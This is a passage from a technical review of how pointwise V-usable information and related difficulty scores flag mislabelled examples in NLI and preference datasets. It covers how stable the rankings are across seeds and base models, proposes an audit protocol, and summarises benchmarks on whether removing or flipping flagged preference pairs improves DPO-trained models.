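They also fine-tuned BERT on SNLI four times with different seeds. After one epoch, the scores from any two runs had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.90. On SNLI, switching to another model therefore changed the scores only somewhat more than retraining the same one. Training for too long had a comparable effect. Within the same run, scores from the first and tenth epochs had correlations of 0.75 to 0.77, while the correlation between any two epochs checked up to the fifth was above 0.80.

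Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the lower correlations for CoLA to its lower usable information, which makes the estimates noisier. They would expect correlations near zero for a dataset with no usable information. Suppose, for example, that retraining shifts a pair's reward gap with a standard deviation of about 1 point. A true gap of 3 will almost never come out negative, but a true gap of 0.3 will come out negative 38% of the time, and two training runs will give it opposite signs almost half the time. A dataset with little usable information consists largely of pairs with small gaps like this.

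The four models are all small, date from 2018 and 2019, and resemble one another, which Ethayarajh and colleagues give as a reason to expect agreement on SNLI. In an appendix, they test a larger model, RoBERTa-large, on CoLA and report that the earlier trends still hold. Those trends concern dataset averages. For example, models that extract more usable information tend to be more accurate. Two models can extract the same number of bits from CoLA and still differ in which sentences are hard for them.

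### From a correlation to a reading list

An auditor reads only the bottom of the ranking, so two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.8 can still produce different reading lists. If the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, their correlation determines how much the lists overlap. The table gives the share of one model's list that also appears on the other's.

| Correlation | Where it occurs | Overlap of the lowest 10% | Overlap of the lowest 5% |
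|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | BERT on SNLI, different seeds | 66% | 60% |
| 0.80 | SNLI, lower bound across models | 56% | 50% |
| 0.65 | CoLA, upper bound across models | 43% | 35% |
| 0.50 | Illustration | 32% | 24% |
| 0.40 | CoLA, lower bound across models | 27% | 19% |
| 0 | Unrelated scores | 10% | 5% |

Suppose an auditor uses the scores to choose 5,000 of 100,000 pairs to read. If a second model's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the first model's, switching models would replace half of the chosen pairs. At a correlation of 0.5, it would replace about 3,800. The fraction of pairs that both models select also shrinks as the list gets shorter, so an auditor with less time depends more on the choice of model.

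Real PVI scores are skewed towards very low values, so the true overlap could be higher or lower than in the table. An auditor who has two sets of scores should count the shared pairs directly.

There seem to be no published cross-model correlations for PVI on preference data. They would probably look more like those for CoLA than those for SNLI, though this is an inference. BERT extracts about 1.2 of the 1.58 bits available on SNLI. On data as noisy as HH-RLHF, even a perfect predictor might extract only 0.2 to 0.3 of the 1 bit available, so a large share of the pairs should have true gaps small enough for training noise to matter. If the inference is right, two reward models that each flag the lowest 5% of pairs might have only a fifth to a third of their flagged pairs in common.

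### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a large model several times takes a lot of compute. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the two fine-tuned models with two prompts to a single model. One prompt contains a few labelled examples followed by the input to be scored. The other contains the same labels but no inputs. In-context PVI is the log-probability of the recorded label after the first prompt minus its log-probability after the second. Each label is written as a number, such as 0 for "unacceptable" and 1 for "acceptable", so the model has to predict only one token.

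Researchers tested eight models, from the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 to a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, on seven datasets. They then changed which examples were in the prompt, or how many, and checked how much the scores changed.

| What changed | Mean correlation | Median correlation | Share above 0.6 | Share below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which examples the prompt contained | 0.55 | 0.71 | 59.4% | 22.9% |
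| How many examples it contained | 0.44 | 0.74 | 57.6% | 29.9% |

Lu and colleagues call this a considerable degree of consistency. The medians support that description, but in almost a quarter of cases, scores computed with different examples had a correlation below 0.3, which is too low for the scores to be much use in deciding what to read.

They also report that a statistical test mostly found no significant differences between sets of examples. The test compares average scores, which can be the same even when two prompts rank the individual examples differently. Its p-values also match those of a test on only six averages for each model and dataset (three sets of examples times two prompt lengths), and a test that small could have missed all but large differences.

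Related models produced more similar scores than unrelated ones. The scores from GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which come from the same research group, were much more alike than those from GPT-2 and Alpaca-13B. This similarity doesn't prove that the scores are good. Average accuracy across the models on SNLI was 34%, about chance for three labels, so the smaller models had hardly learned the task. Two such models could still produce similar scores if they shared a bias, such as favouring the answer "1".

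A comparison with human annotators supports this suspicion. Examples that people agree on should usually be easier, so PVI should tend to rise with annotator agreement. PVI from a fine-tuned BERT does, with a correlation of 0.37 on 500 SNLI examples. For GPT-J with three examples in the prompt, the correlation on SNLI was −0.20. For GPT-3 it was 0.17 on SNLI and 0.22 on MultiNLI, where BERT's was 0.23. Lu and colleagues conclude that larger models give more reliable in-context scores, and recommend ordinary PVI for models small enough to fine-tune. The best models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-3, so their scores might be more reliable still.

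In-context PVI has two other drawbacks for an audit. With only three or four examples in the prompt, a model cannot learn how common each label is, so the null term doesn't reflect label frequency as it should in a dataset where, say, 10% of exchanges are unsafe. The scores are also on a different scale. BERT's lowest score on the CoLA test set was −4.62 bits, whereas GPT-3's average score for a wrong CoLA prediction was −7.68. A cut-off of −5 bits would flag nothing with BERT and probably most of the examples GPT-3 got wrong. When comparing models, an auditor should flag a fixed share of the examples, starting with the lowest scores, instead of everything below a fixed number of bits.

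### Forty runs of an image classifier

The most thorough study of this problem is *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024), by Kwok, Anand and colleagues. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, 40 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, and computed several difficulty scores for each training image, including its average loss during training. They also trained 20 copies each of wider, deeper, narrower and shallower variants of ResNet and of VGG, another type of image classifier.

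Hard images generally varied more between runs than easy ones, so the rankings are less reliable for anyone who inspects the hardest images first. Even when Kwok and colleagues compared two rankings that each averaged five runs, the median image moved by 3% to 10% of the dataset, depending on the score. That is 1,500 to 5,000 places among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The upper end of the 95% interval for these moves was between 10% and 40% of the dataset. When they used the averages to split the images into an easy half and a hard half, 5% to 20% of the images switched halves.

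The scores also depended on the type of model. Kwok and colleagues looked for the images whose scores differed most reliably between models. For most scoring methods, the scores of eight of these images were enough to tell every VGG-16 run from every ResNet-20 run, while the eight most stable images did no better than chance. The images whose scores differed most reliably also looked harder.

This result shows that some images have reliably different scores under the two architectures, but eight such images out of 50,000 are weak evidence of how much the rest of the ranking changes. With 20 runs per model, even a small difference can be statistically reliable. The study also scored images that the models had trained on, and it trained the models from scratch. Fine-tuning instead starts every run from the same pretrained network, which may make the runs more alike, and BERT runs with different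 seeds did agree well on SNLI.

Kwok and colleagues also found that different scores from the same models mostly measure the same thing, with a single underlying dimension accounting for about 85% of the variation among them. An auditor who computes PVI, training loss and data-map confidence with one model therefore gets little more evidence than from any one of these scores, and would do better to use the computing time for a second model.

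How many runs to average depends on how noisy one run is. If single runs correlate at *r* and their noise is independent, averages of *k* runs correlate at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.5, averaging five runs raises the correlation to 0.83. The overlap between the lowest tenths rises from 32% to about 60%, assuming normal scores as before. But averaging over seeds removes only training noise. Every run of a Llama-based reward model starts from Llama, so any effects of that starting point that all the runs share remain in the average.

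### Data maps drawn by smaller models

Evidence on language models is more encouraging, provided the scoring model is good enough. In *FTFT*, Du, Gatt and Nguyen (2023) asked whether a model that needs little compute can produce the data map for one that needs much more. They used each of several models to select the third of MultiNLI with the highest variability, then trained DeBERTaV3-large on each selection. They tested it on ordinary MultiNLI examples and on Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to fool such models. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the first of Adversarial NLI's three rounds.

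| Model that drew the map | Its own accuracy on MultiNLI | DeBERTaV3-large on MultiNLI | DeBERTaV3-large on Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 67.3 | 89.3 | 42.5 |
| ELECTRA-small | 82.1 | 90.8 | 50.7 |
| BERT-large | 86.3 | 89.4 | 62.0 |
| DeBERTaV3-small | 87.8 | 90.8 | 60.1 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 91.2 | 90.9 | 59.0 |
| None (all the data) | – | 91.2 | 59.9 |

Training data selected with DeBERTaV3-small worked as well as data selected with DeBERTaV3-large, which has about seven times as many parameters. Selecting data with the maps from TinyBERT and ELECTRA-small seriously harmed the trained model, though its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI barely fell. Results were similar for hate speech, where TinyBERT's selection again did much worse than those of the stronger models.

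Du and colleagues traced the failures to how weak models learn. A capable model learns the easy examples almost at once and the hard ones gradually, so the hard ones have high variability. A weak model spends all of training on the easy examples and never learns the hard ones. The easy examples therefore have high variability, while the probability of the recorded label stays close to zero for the hard ones. An auditor would read the examples with the lowest probabilities, and a weak model would fill that group with correct labels that it had failed to learn.

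Du and colleagues directly counted the examples that different models selected in common, since equal test results could come from two different thirds of MultiNLI that are equally good training data. Different sizes of DeBERTaV3 shared only slightly fewer high-variability examples than different seeds of one size. This is the right kind of measurement, but it covers only one family of models, and it covers the high-variability region instead of the lowest-confidence one.

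### Preference pairs and model size

The closest evidence on preference data comes from Gao and colleagues, who recorded when language models learned each of 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs. They counted a pair as learned at the training step after which its DPO reward gap stayed above a threshold. They ran 40 training runs, with four models and ten different training subsets for each. Each model learned the pairs in a consistent order from run to run, and Gao and colleagues report that the order was also consistent across models.

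This counts against the inference that preference data behaves like CoLA. But UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 and are presumably more consistent than crowd workers' labels, and consistent labels are easier to learn. A dataset labeled by crowd workers, such as HH-RLHF, would be a harder test.

Gao and colleagues also found that larger models can learn from harder pairs. They sorted about 7,000 pairs from easy to hard and trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on them. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, did best after the easiest 64% of the pairs, and the largest, with 14 billion, did best after the easiest 81%. These figures are approximate because they are the peaks of curves fitted to scattered results. If they are roughly right, about a sixth of the pairs are too hard for the small model but useful to the large one, and a small model's low score for one of those pairs is poor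 evidence that the label is wrong.

They argue that most hard pairs are not errors, because flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. That test doesn't settle the matter, because even if a quarter of those labels were wrong, flipping all of them would create three new errors for every one it fixed.

### Reward models with different base models

Developers make a reward model by fine-tuning an existing language model, called the base model. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models from the same base model, Gemma-2B, with the same preference data and settings. The ten models gave widely different rewards to the same short answer about who created Superman.

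This variation is less of a problem for an audit than it looks, because PVI depends only on the reward gap. Ten models could give that answer ten different rewards and still produce identical gaps, so the spread of rewards for single responses doesn't measure how much the gaps vary.

Differences between base models are more worrying because they are systematic. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models, built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "friends". In earlier work, the choice of base model accounted for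 27% of the variance in how differently the reward models ranked tokens.

To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the difference between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then held steady without closing. In experiments with another dataset, removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen differed from both of the others even with that much data. HelpSteer2 has about 10,700 pairs, so an auditor who fine-tunes on it alone should expect the base model to matter a good deal.

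Such a bias could decide which labels look suspicious. Suppose a user is choosing between a job abroad and staying near her parents, and the annotator prefers a response that stresses family to one that stresses her independence. A Llama-based reward model might give that label a lower score than a Gemma-based one, even though the annotator's choice is reasonable. Christian and colleagues studied mainly one-word answers, so nobody knows how often this happens with full responses. The effect may be negligible on questions with factual answers.

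*RewardBench 2* documents a different bias, in which reward models rank responses from their own base model or its relatives slightly higher than other reward models do, even when the training data is the same. In a dataset whose responses come from several language models, a Llama-based auditor would therefore be slightly too likely to flag labels that reject a Llama response.

Using several base models should cancel some of these leans, but it cannot remove mistakes that all the models share. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared reward models built on 40 base models. To check the labels in RewardBench, its researchers sampled 50 of the pairs that their ten best models most often got wrong. Three doctoral students in language processing judged each pair, and their majority verdict matched the recorded label for 49 of the 50, so the models were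 wrong on those pairs.

On HH-RLHF, by contrast, GPT-4 agreed with only 16% of the labels that ten reward models ranked lowest. The most likely explanation is that the two datasets differ in how many wrong labels they contain. RewardBench seems to contain very few, so when models disagree with a label there, the models are nearly always wrong, even if many of them make the same mistake. An auditor who doesn't know a dataset's error rate can't tell from agreement among models alone whether the labels or the models are wrong.

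### A protocol for reporting model dependence

An auditor can measure most of this dependence directly. The following design assumes a dataset of 100,000 pairs and time to read about 5,000.

1. **Pick three base models from different developers**, for example a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen. Test a reward model built on each with a separate set of carefully checked labels, and replace any that does badly. Accuracy on the audited dataset is not a good test, because noisy labels hold it down even for a strong model.
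2. **Train six seeds of each**, with two-fold cross-fitting and the same folds throughout. This takes 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 fine-tuning runs. Stop each when held-out loss is lowest.
3. **Average the PVI of three seeds at a time.** Each base model then has two separate averages, and each average produces its own ranking.
4. **Flag the lowest 5% of every ranking**, which is 5,000 pairs. Fix this share before looking at any scores.
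5. **Count the shared pairs** and divide by 5,000, first for the two rankings from the same base model, then for rankings from different base models. Unrelated rankings would share 5%.
6. **Have people read random samples** of the pairs that all three base models flag, the pairs that only one flags, and the pairs that none flags. Readers should not know which group a pair came from, and should judge whether a careful person could defend the recorded label.

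Comparing the two overlaps in step 5 helps show whether the instability comes from the choice of base model or from training noise. If rankings from the same base model share 70% of their flagged pairs and rankings from different base models share 35%, the choice of base model matters, and more seeds will not help. If both figures are near 35%, most of the instability comes from training noise, and averaging scores over more seeds should reduce it.

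Step 6 gives an error rate for each group. If readers reject 40% of the labels that all three base models flag and 10% of those that only one flags, it makes sense to read the pairs that all three flag first. If the two rates are similar, agreement among the models adds little evidence that a label is wrong, and letting several reward models vote on which labels to change would be hard to justify. The auditor should publish the scores with both overlaps, all three error rates, and the exact base models, seeds and prompt format, so that someone with a different model can check how many of the same pairs it flags.

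## Whether removing flagged examples gives better-behaved models

Finding wrong labels helps a developer only if acting on them improves the trained model. How much the model can improve depends on how much the wrong labels harm it, which researchers have measured by deliberately flipping labels.

### How much wrong labels hurt

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports that 10% more flipped preferences can cut alignment performance by 30%, but this holds only for data that is already very noisy. The figure is commonly repeated, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites it to motivate a training loss that tolerates flipped labels.

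Gao, Alon and Metzler used DPO to train a language model with 770 million parameters on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and holding helpful conversations. They treated a larger reward model's preferences as the ground truth. They used the reward model to label pairs of the small model's own responses, then corrupted a chosen share of the labels before training. After training, they used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model beat the starting model.

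When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% of labels wrong, but did harm at 50%.

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If a share *n* of labels is wrong, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones by 1 − 2*n* of the dataset. This lead is 80% of the dataset when 10% of labels are wrong, and 20% when 40% are wrong. Raising the error rate from 10% to 20% therefore removes a quarter of the lead, while raising it from 40% to 50% removes all of it. If about a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong, as its agreement rate suggests, the dataset is on the flatter part of the curve, and cutting the error rate to 15% would gain less than 10 points.

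Results from Shen and colleagues seem at first to contradict even this modest effect. The researchers flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models from four base models. The reward models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy, and Shen and colleagues call the datasets "extremely noise invariant".

Reporting accuracy as a share of its peak makes a weak model look better than it is, because guessing is right half of the time. If a reward model's peak is 70%, guessing would still score 71% of that peak. The worst case, Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, kept 79% of its peak, which would be an accuracy of about 55% if the peak were 70%. HH-RLHF also had noisy labels before any were flipped. If a quarter of them were already wrong, flipping 30% at random makes 40% wrong in total, which is where Gao, Alon and Metzler's curve becomes steep.

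The two studies also measured different things. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, and randomly flipping labels rarely changes that. Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is 2, so that people choose the better one 88% of the time. After 30% of labels are flipped, the labels favour it 65% of the time, and the reward gap that fits them falls to 0.63. The reward model still ranks the pair correctly, but with much less confidence. Shen and colleagues found that predicted probabilities moved closer to 0.5 in this way as they added noise.

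A smaller gap matters when the labels train an assistant, because DPO moves the model until its own gaps match the odds in the labels. Noisy labels therefore move the model less far from where it started. Flipping 30% of perfectly predictable labels would also cut usable information from 1 bit to 0.12, although an ideal model could still pick the better response every time.

### Filters that ignore the recorded label

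Gao, Alon and Metzler also looked for remedies and found that stronger regularisation, which limits how far training can move the model, generally failed to help and sometimes hurt. Dropping pairs in which the reward model had little confidence helped when the errors fell mostly on close pairs, but not when labels were flipped at random. In the first case, a confidence threshold of 0.8 gave consistent gains even though it discarded more than half of the data.

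That failure is weak evidence about PVI. The filter apparently used the size of the reward gap and ignored which response the label favoured, since a threshold of 0.5 removed no pairs. It could therefore remove pairs with similar rewards but could not detect a label that contradicted the reward model. PVI from the same reward model would have been negative for every flipped pair, but that model defined the correct labels in this experiment, and an auditor of real data has no such model.

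Discarding data can also make the trained model worse, as happened at very high thresholds. In pretraining, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that large enough models, trained for long enough, did better on unfiltered web text than on any of five filtered versions. Bad examples probably do more harm in preference data, because a flipped label pushes the model in the opposite direction from correct labels on similar pairs, whereas a garbled web page seldom contradicts other pages.

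### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

The broadest test on existing labels is PrefCleanBench, in which Yeh and Li applied 13 cleaning methods to HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. For each cleaned dataset, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to imitate the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO. They compared the result with a model trained the same way on the original data. The methods flag pairs in several ways:

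- **GPT-4o judge:** the rejected response gets the higher score.
- **Reward gap:** the pair is among the lowest 10% to 40% by average gap, using eight models trained on the dataset.
- **Voting:** more than half, or all, of six public reward models prefer the rejected response.
- **Prompt tags:** another model tags each prompt by topic and intent, and only the 6,000 most complex or most varied prompts stay. The labels play no part.
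- **Instruction-following difficulty (IFD):** the chosen response has an IFD that is above 1 or very low, or the difference between the two responses' IFDs is small.

The first number in each cell of the table is the average reward a separate reward model gave the trained model's responses. The second is the win-tie rate, the percentage of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o rated the trained model's response at least as highly as the one from the model trained on uncleaned data.

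| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.11 / 49.0 | 4.19 / 67.5 | 6.93 / 73.0 | 5.66 / 47.0 |
| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.77 / 57.0 | 3.99 / 58.5 | 5.75 / 62.5 | 5.30 / 51.5 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 / 68.0 | 3.89 / 68.0 | 6.48 / 66.5 | 6.53 / 63.5 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 / 52.0 | 4.11 / 69.0 | 6.13 / 64.5 | 5.21 / 46.5 |
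| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 / 61.5 | 4.05 / 63.0 | 3.27 / 52.5 | 5.21 / 52.0 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 / 62.5 | 4.02 / 63.0 | 3.20 / 55.5 | 5.37 / 42.0 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 / 70.5 | 4.25 / 65.0 | 8.48 / 77.0 | 6.83 / 75.0 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 / 69.5 | 4.03 / 63.5 | 3.18 / 55.0 | 5.46 / 49.5 |
| Tags, most complex | 6.72 / 76.0 | 4.00 / 63.5 | 7.03 / 78.0 | 6.52 / 55.0 |
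| Tags, most varied | 6.77 / 69.5 | 3.91 / 63.5 | 7.17 / 71.0 | 6.68 / 62.5 |
| IFD of chosen response, remove | 3.97 / 38.5 | 3.84 / 58.0 | 6.24 / 67.5 | 5.83 / 53.0 |
| IFD difference, remove | 5.82 / 73.0 | 3.99 / 69.0 | 7.11 / 77.0 | 6.75 / 65.0 |
| IFD difference, flip | 5.33 / 56.5 | 4.07 / 65.0 | 5.23 / 66.0 | 5.50 / 47.5 |

Removing the pairs that most of the six reward models voted against gave the highest average reward on every dataset. Scoring all of HH-RLHF this way took under 6 hours on four H200 GPUs, compared with up to 16 hours for the reward-gap method.

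Removing flagged pairs gave a higher average reward than flipping their labels in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had flagged and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Neither response to such a prompt is much good, so flipping the label cannot fix the pair. Some flagged labels were already correct, and flipping made them wrong.

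Cleaning the data lowered the average reward more often than it raised it. The reward rose in 22 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset, and in only 3 of 13 on UltraFeedback.

### How far to trust the benchmark

Win-tie rates look much better, with 45 of the 52 above 50%, but they count ties as wins for cleaning. If GPT-4o calls a fifth of comparisons a tie, two equally good models each get 60%. Flipping by majority vote on PKU-SafeRLHF halved the average reward but still got a win-tie rate of 55%. With 200 prompts, a rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so many of the differences between methods could be due to chance. GPT-4o was the only judge for these rates, although Yeh and Li found good agreement between it and human annotators on a sample of 50.

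On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six reward models voted against cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing those that at least four voted against raised it to 8.48. The second group includes the first, so label quality alone seems unlikely to explain both results. The three lowest averages on this dataset are all close to 3.2, which might mean that training leads the model to adopt one of two styles of answering, but the averages cannot confirm this.

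Yeh and Li attribute the success of majority voting to the use of several judges. When both responses are harmful, they argue, a single judge has to pick one and so keeps the pair about half the time, whereas a committee splits and is more likely to remove it. But removal takes four of six votes, so an evenly split committee keeps the pair. If each judge voted independently at random, the committee would remove the pair 34% of the time, compared with 50% for a single judge. Majority voting may have worked because the committee contained better judges.

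Majority removal may also have had an advantage in the scoring, since a public reward model graded assistants trained on data that other public reward models had chosen. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two more reward models. With one, majority removal came first on all four datasets. With the other, which came from the developer of one of the six voting models, it came first on only two, and training on the uncleaned data scored highest on UltraFeedback.

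A more serious gap is that no method in the comparison removes pairs at random. On HH-RLHF, both tag methods beat the full dataset while keeping only 6,000 prompts, under 4% of the training set. Choosing the most complex prompts gave the highest win-tie rate on that dataset. A developer can therefore improve the model by discarding 96% of the data without checking any labels, so an improvement after cleaning is weak evidence that the cleaning removed errors. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without verified labels, they cannot measure how many errors each method catches or how many good pairs it discards.

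### The scores closest to PVI

The reward-gap method is the closest the benchmark comes to testing PVI, but its models had trained on the pairs they scored, which probably hid some errors. Removing the lowest-ranked pairs reduced the average reward on UltraFeedback, barely changed it on HelpSteer2, and raised it slightly on the other two datasets.

Even these results depend on how many pairs Yeh and Li removed. They tried four removal rates for each dataset and used the one with the best final performance in the main comparison, which favours methods with an adjustable rate. In most cases, they seem to have judged performance by win-tie rate. The next table gives the average reward at every removal rate.

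| Dataset and score | No cleaning | 10% removed | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, reward gap | 6.00 | 6.14 | 5.93 | 6.33 | 6.06 |
| HH-RLHF, IFD difference | 6.00 | 6.06 | 5.78 | 5.82 | 5.80 |
| UltraFeedback, reward gap | 4.11 | 3.99 | 3.89 | 3.84 | 3.73 |
| UltraFeedback, IFD difference | 4.11 | 4.17 | 3.72 | 3.71 | 3.99 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, reward gap | 6.32 | 6.00 | 6.48 | 5.88 | 5.87 |
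| PKU-SafeRLHF, IFD difference | 6.32 | 7.11 | 6.32 | 6.93 | 6.72 |
| HelpSteer2, reward gap | 6.51 | 5.66 | 6.53 | 6.40 | 6.54 |
| HelpSteer2, IFD difference | 6.51 | 5.81 | 6.56 | 6.75 | 6.71 |

Reward-gap removal beat no cleaning in 6 of 16 cases, and IFD-difference removal did so in 9. Yeh and Li put the best removal rate at 20% to 30%, near the estimated noise rate in HH-RLHF, but the averages show no clear peak there. They vary between neighbouring rates, by almost a full point on HelpSteer2, so much of the variation is probably training noise. Gains of 0.1 to 0.3 points are too small to stand out from that noise, but the gains from majority voting, 1.3 points on HH-RLHF and 2.2 on PKU-SafeRLHF, are large enough.

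Those two gains also appeared with other base models. Yeh and Li retrained Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, phi-2 and Llama 3.2 1B on the data cleaned by majority vote, and the average reward rose for all four on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Counting the original Llama 3 8B, it rose for three of five models on UltraFeedback and two of five on HelpSteer2, mostly by small amounts. Selecting complex prompts was less reliable, improving 10 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Majority voting also raised the average reward in 30 of 32 tests across eight training algorithms. Yeh and Li did not run these transfer tests for the reward gap or IFD, so the results can't show whether the effects of cleaning by a score like PVI would carry over to another model.

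### Which pairs to keep

Other studies train on a selected subset and discard the rest. Their findings conflict on which pairs are worth keeping, and *Less is More* is the most informative because it tests opposite ends of the same rankings. It trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO on 2,000 pairs at a time, picked by the gap from a public reward model, by an implicit gap, or by the difference in IFD. The implicit gap came from a model trained on 2,000 random pairs from the same dataset. Nearly all the other pairs were new to that model, so ranking by its gap amounts to ranking by PVI.

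The table gives win rates in per cent, judged by GPT-4. TL;DR is a set of human judgements of Reddit summaries.

| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |
| Random 2,000 | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Reward-model gap: highest | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Reward-model gap: near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Reward-model gap: lowest | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
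| Implicit gap: highest | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit gap: near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit gap: lowest | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| IFD difference: highest | 1.8 | 11.3 | 72.1 |
| IFD difference: near zero | 41.3 | 90.0 | 83.6 |
| IFD difference: lowest | 55.3 | 64.5 | 54.5 |
| Both gaps combined: highest | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |

Models trained on the pairs with the lowest gaps did worse than models trained on random pairs every time, usually by a wide margin. Models trained on pairs with gaps near zero also always did worse than random, which counts against the small-gap argument. Choosing the pairs with the highest gaps was less dependable, since with each of the two gap measures it did worse than random selection on one dataset. IFD was erratic on TL;DR, where its highest-scoring pairs produced a nearly useless model, while its lowest-scoring pairs produced a better model than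 the full dataset did.

The researchers' own method converts each gap into a probability *p* that the label is right and combines the two as *p*₁*p*₂ / [*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)]. Two values of 0.9 give 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5, so a pair ranks near the top only if neither source gives its label a low probability. The method did well on all three datasets, though training on all of HH-RLHF did slightly better. With a tenth of UltraFeedback, it raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 17.3% to 19.5%.

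Gao, Li and colleagues also kept the pairs with high scores, but far more of them. They trained on the half of UltraFeedback with the lowest held-out loss, and therefore the highest PVI. This gave Llama 3 8B a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 24.9%, compared with 18.2% for ordinary DPO, and Mistral 7B a win rate of 27.1%, compared with 15.1%. Flipping the labels that a public reward model disagreed with added about a point at most.

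These gains are large, but some of them may come from the set-up. Gao, Li and colleagues took the figures for ordinary DPO from another paper. They chose to keep half of the data after seeing results on the same AlpacaEval prompts, though a different judge scored those results. They also note that their method tends to favour longer responses. On MT-Bench, the improvement was at most 0.3 points out of 10.

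Gao, Li and colleagues attribute the harm from low-scoring pairs to the pairs being too difficult for the model to learn. In *Less is More*, however, the loss fell as fast when training on the lowest-gap pairs alone as it did on the highest-gap pairs. A model should struggle with pairs that are too difficult for it, but this one learned them quickly and then behaved badly. This suggests that their labels follow a simple pattern opposed to the one in the rest of the data, such as errors or a minority preference for short answers. Both explanations could be right, because *Less is More* used 2,000 pairs from the extreme end of a ranking, while Gao, Li and colleagues discarded half of theirs.

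Huang, Wu and colleagues combine the two gaps differently, favouring pairs with a large reward-model gap and a small implicit gap, reasoning that the model still has something to learn from them. Training on the best 40% of pairs by this measure beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma on length-adjusted AlpacaEval. The same reward model supplied both the labels and the reward-model gap, so the gap could never contradict a label, and the experiment doesn't test for human labelling mistakes.

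In an earlier version of their measure, Huang, Wu and colleagues kept the sign of the implicit gap. This gave the highest scores to pairs on which the language model and the reward model strongly preferred opposite answers. In one such pair, the reward model preferred the wrong answer by 6.2 and the language model preferred the right one by 5.5. GPT-4 agreed with the labels of pairs chosen this way noticeably less often, so they switched to absolute gaps, which give such pairs a low rank.

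Much of the disagreement among these studies is about whether to keep pairs with large positive gaps or pairs with small ones. The studies agree more about pairs with strongly negative gaps. The exception is that Qi and colleagues got good results with the lowest implicit gaps, but they computed those gaps with somebody else's model, whereas *Less is More* used one trained on the dataset's own labels. A low score probably predicts harm only when the scoring model has learned the labelling rule it is used to check.

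### Removing the easiest examples

Chen and Zhou (2025) used PVI itself to cut training data in *Quality over Quantity*, a different paper from the Verilog study of the same title. They worked on Chinese natural language inference, not preferences, and removed the examples with the *highest* PVI, which they considered redundant. OCNLI and CMNLI contain general sentence pairs, and CINLI contains idioms. The table shows a Chinese BERT model's test accuracy in per cent as they removed more of the highest-PVI examples.

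| Dataset | None removed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCNLI | 69.6 | 68.9 | 66.2 | 62.6 | 49.4 | 23.0 |
| CMNLI | 80.0 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 62.0 | 17.3 |
| CINLI | 91.1 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 89.0 | 77.7 | 48.7 |

Chen and Zhou's abstract reports a performance loss of at most 0.76% when 10% to 30% of the data is removed. The CMNLI results at 10% and 20% fit that figure, but performance on OCNLI fell by 7 points at 30%. Chen and Zhou don't compare these results with removing examples at random, so PVI may have been no better than chance at choosing which examples to remove.

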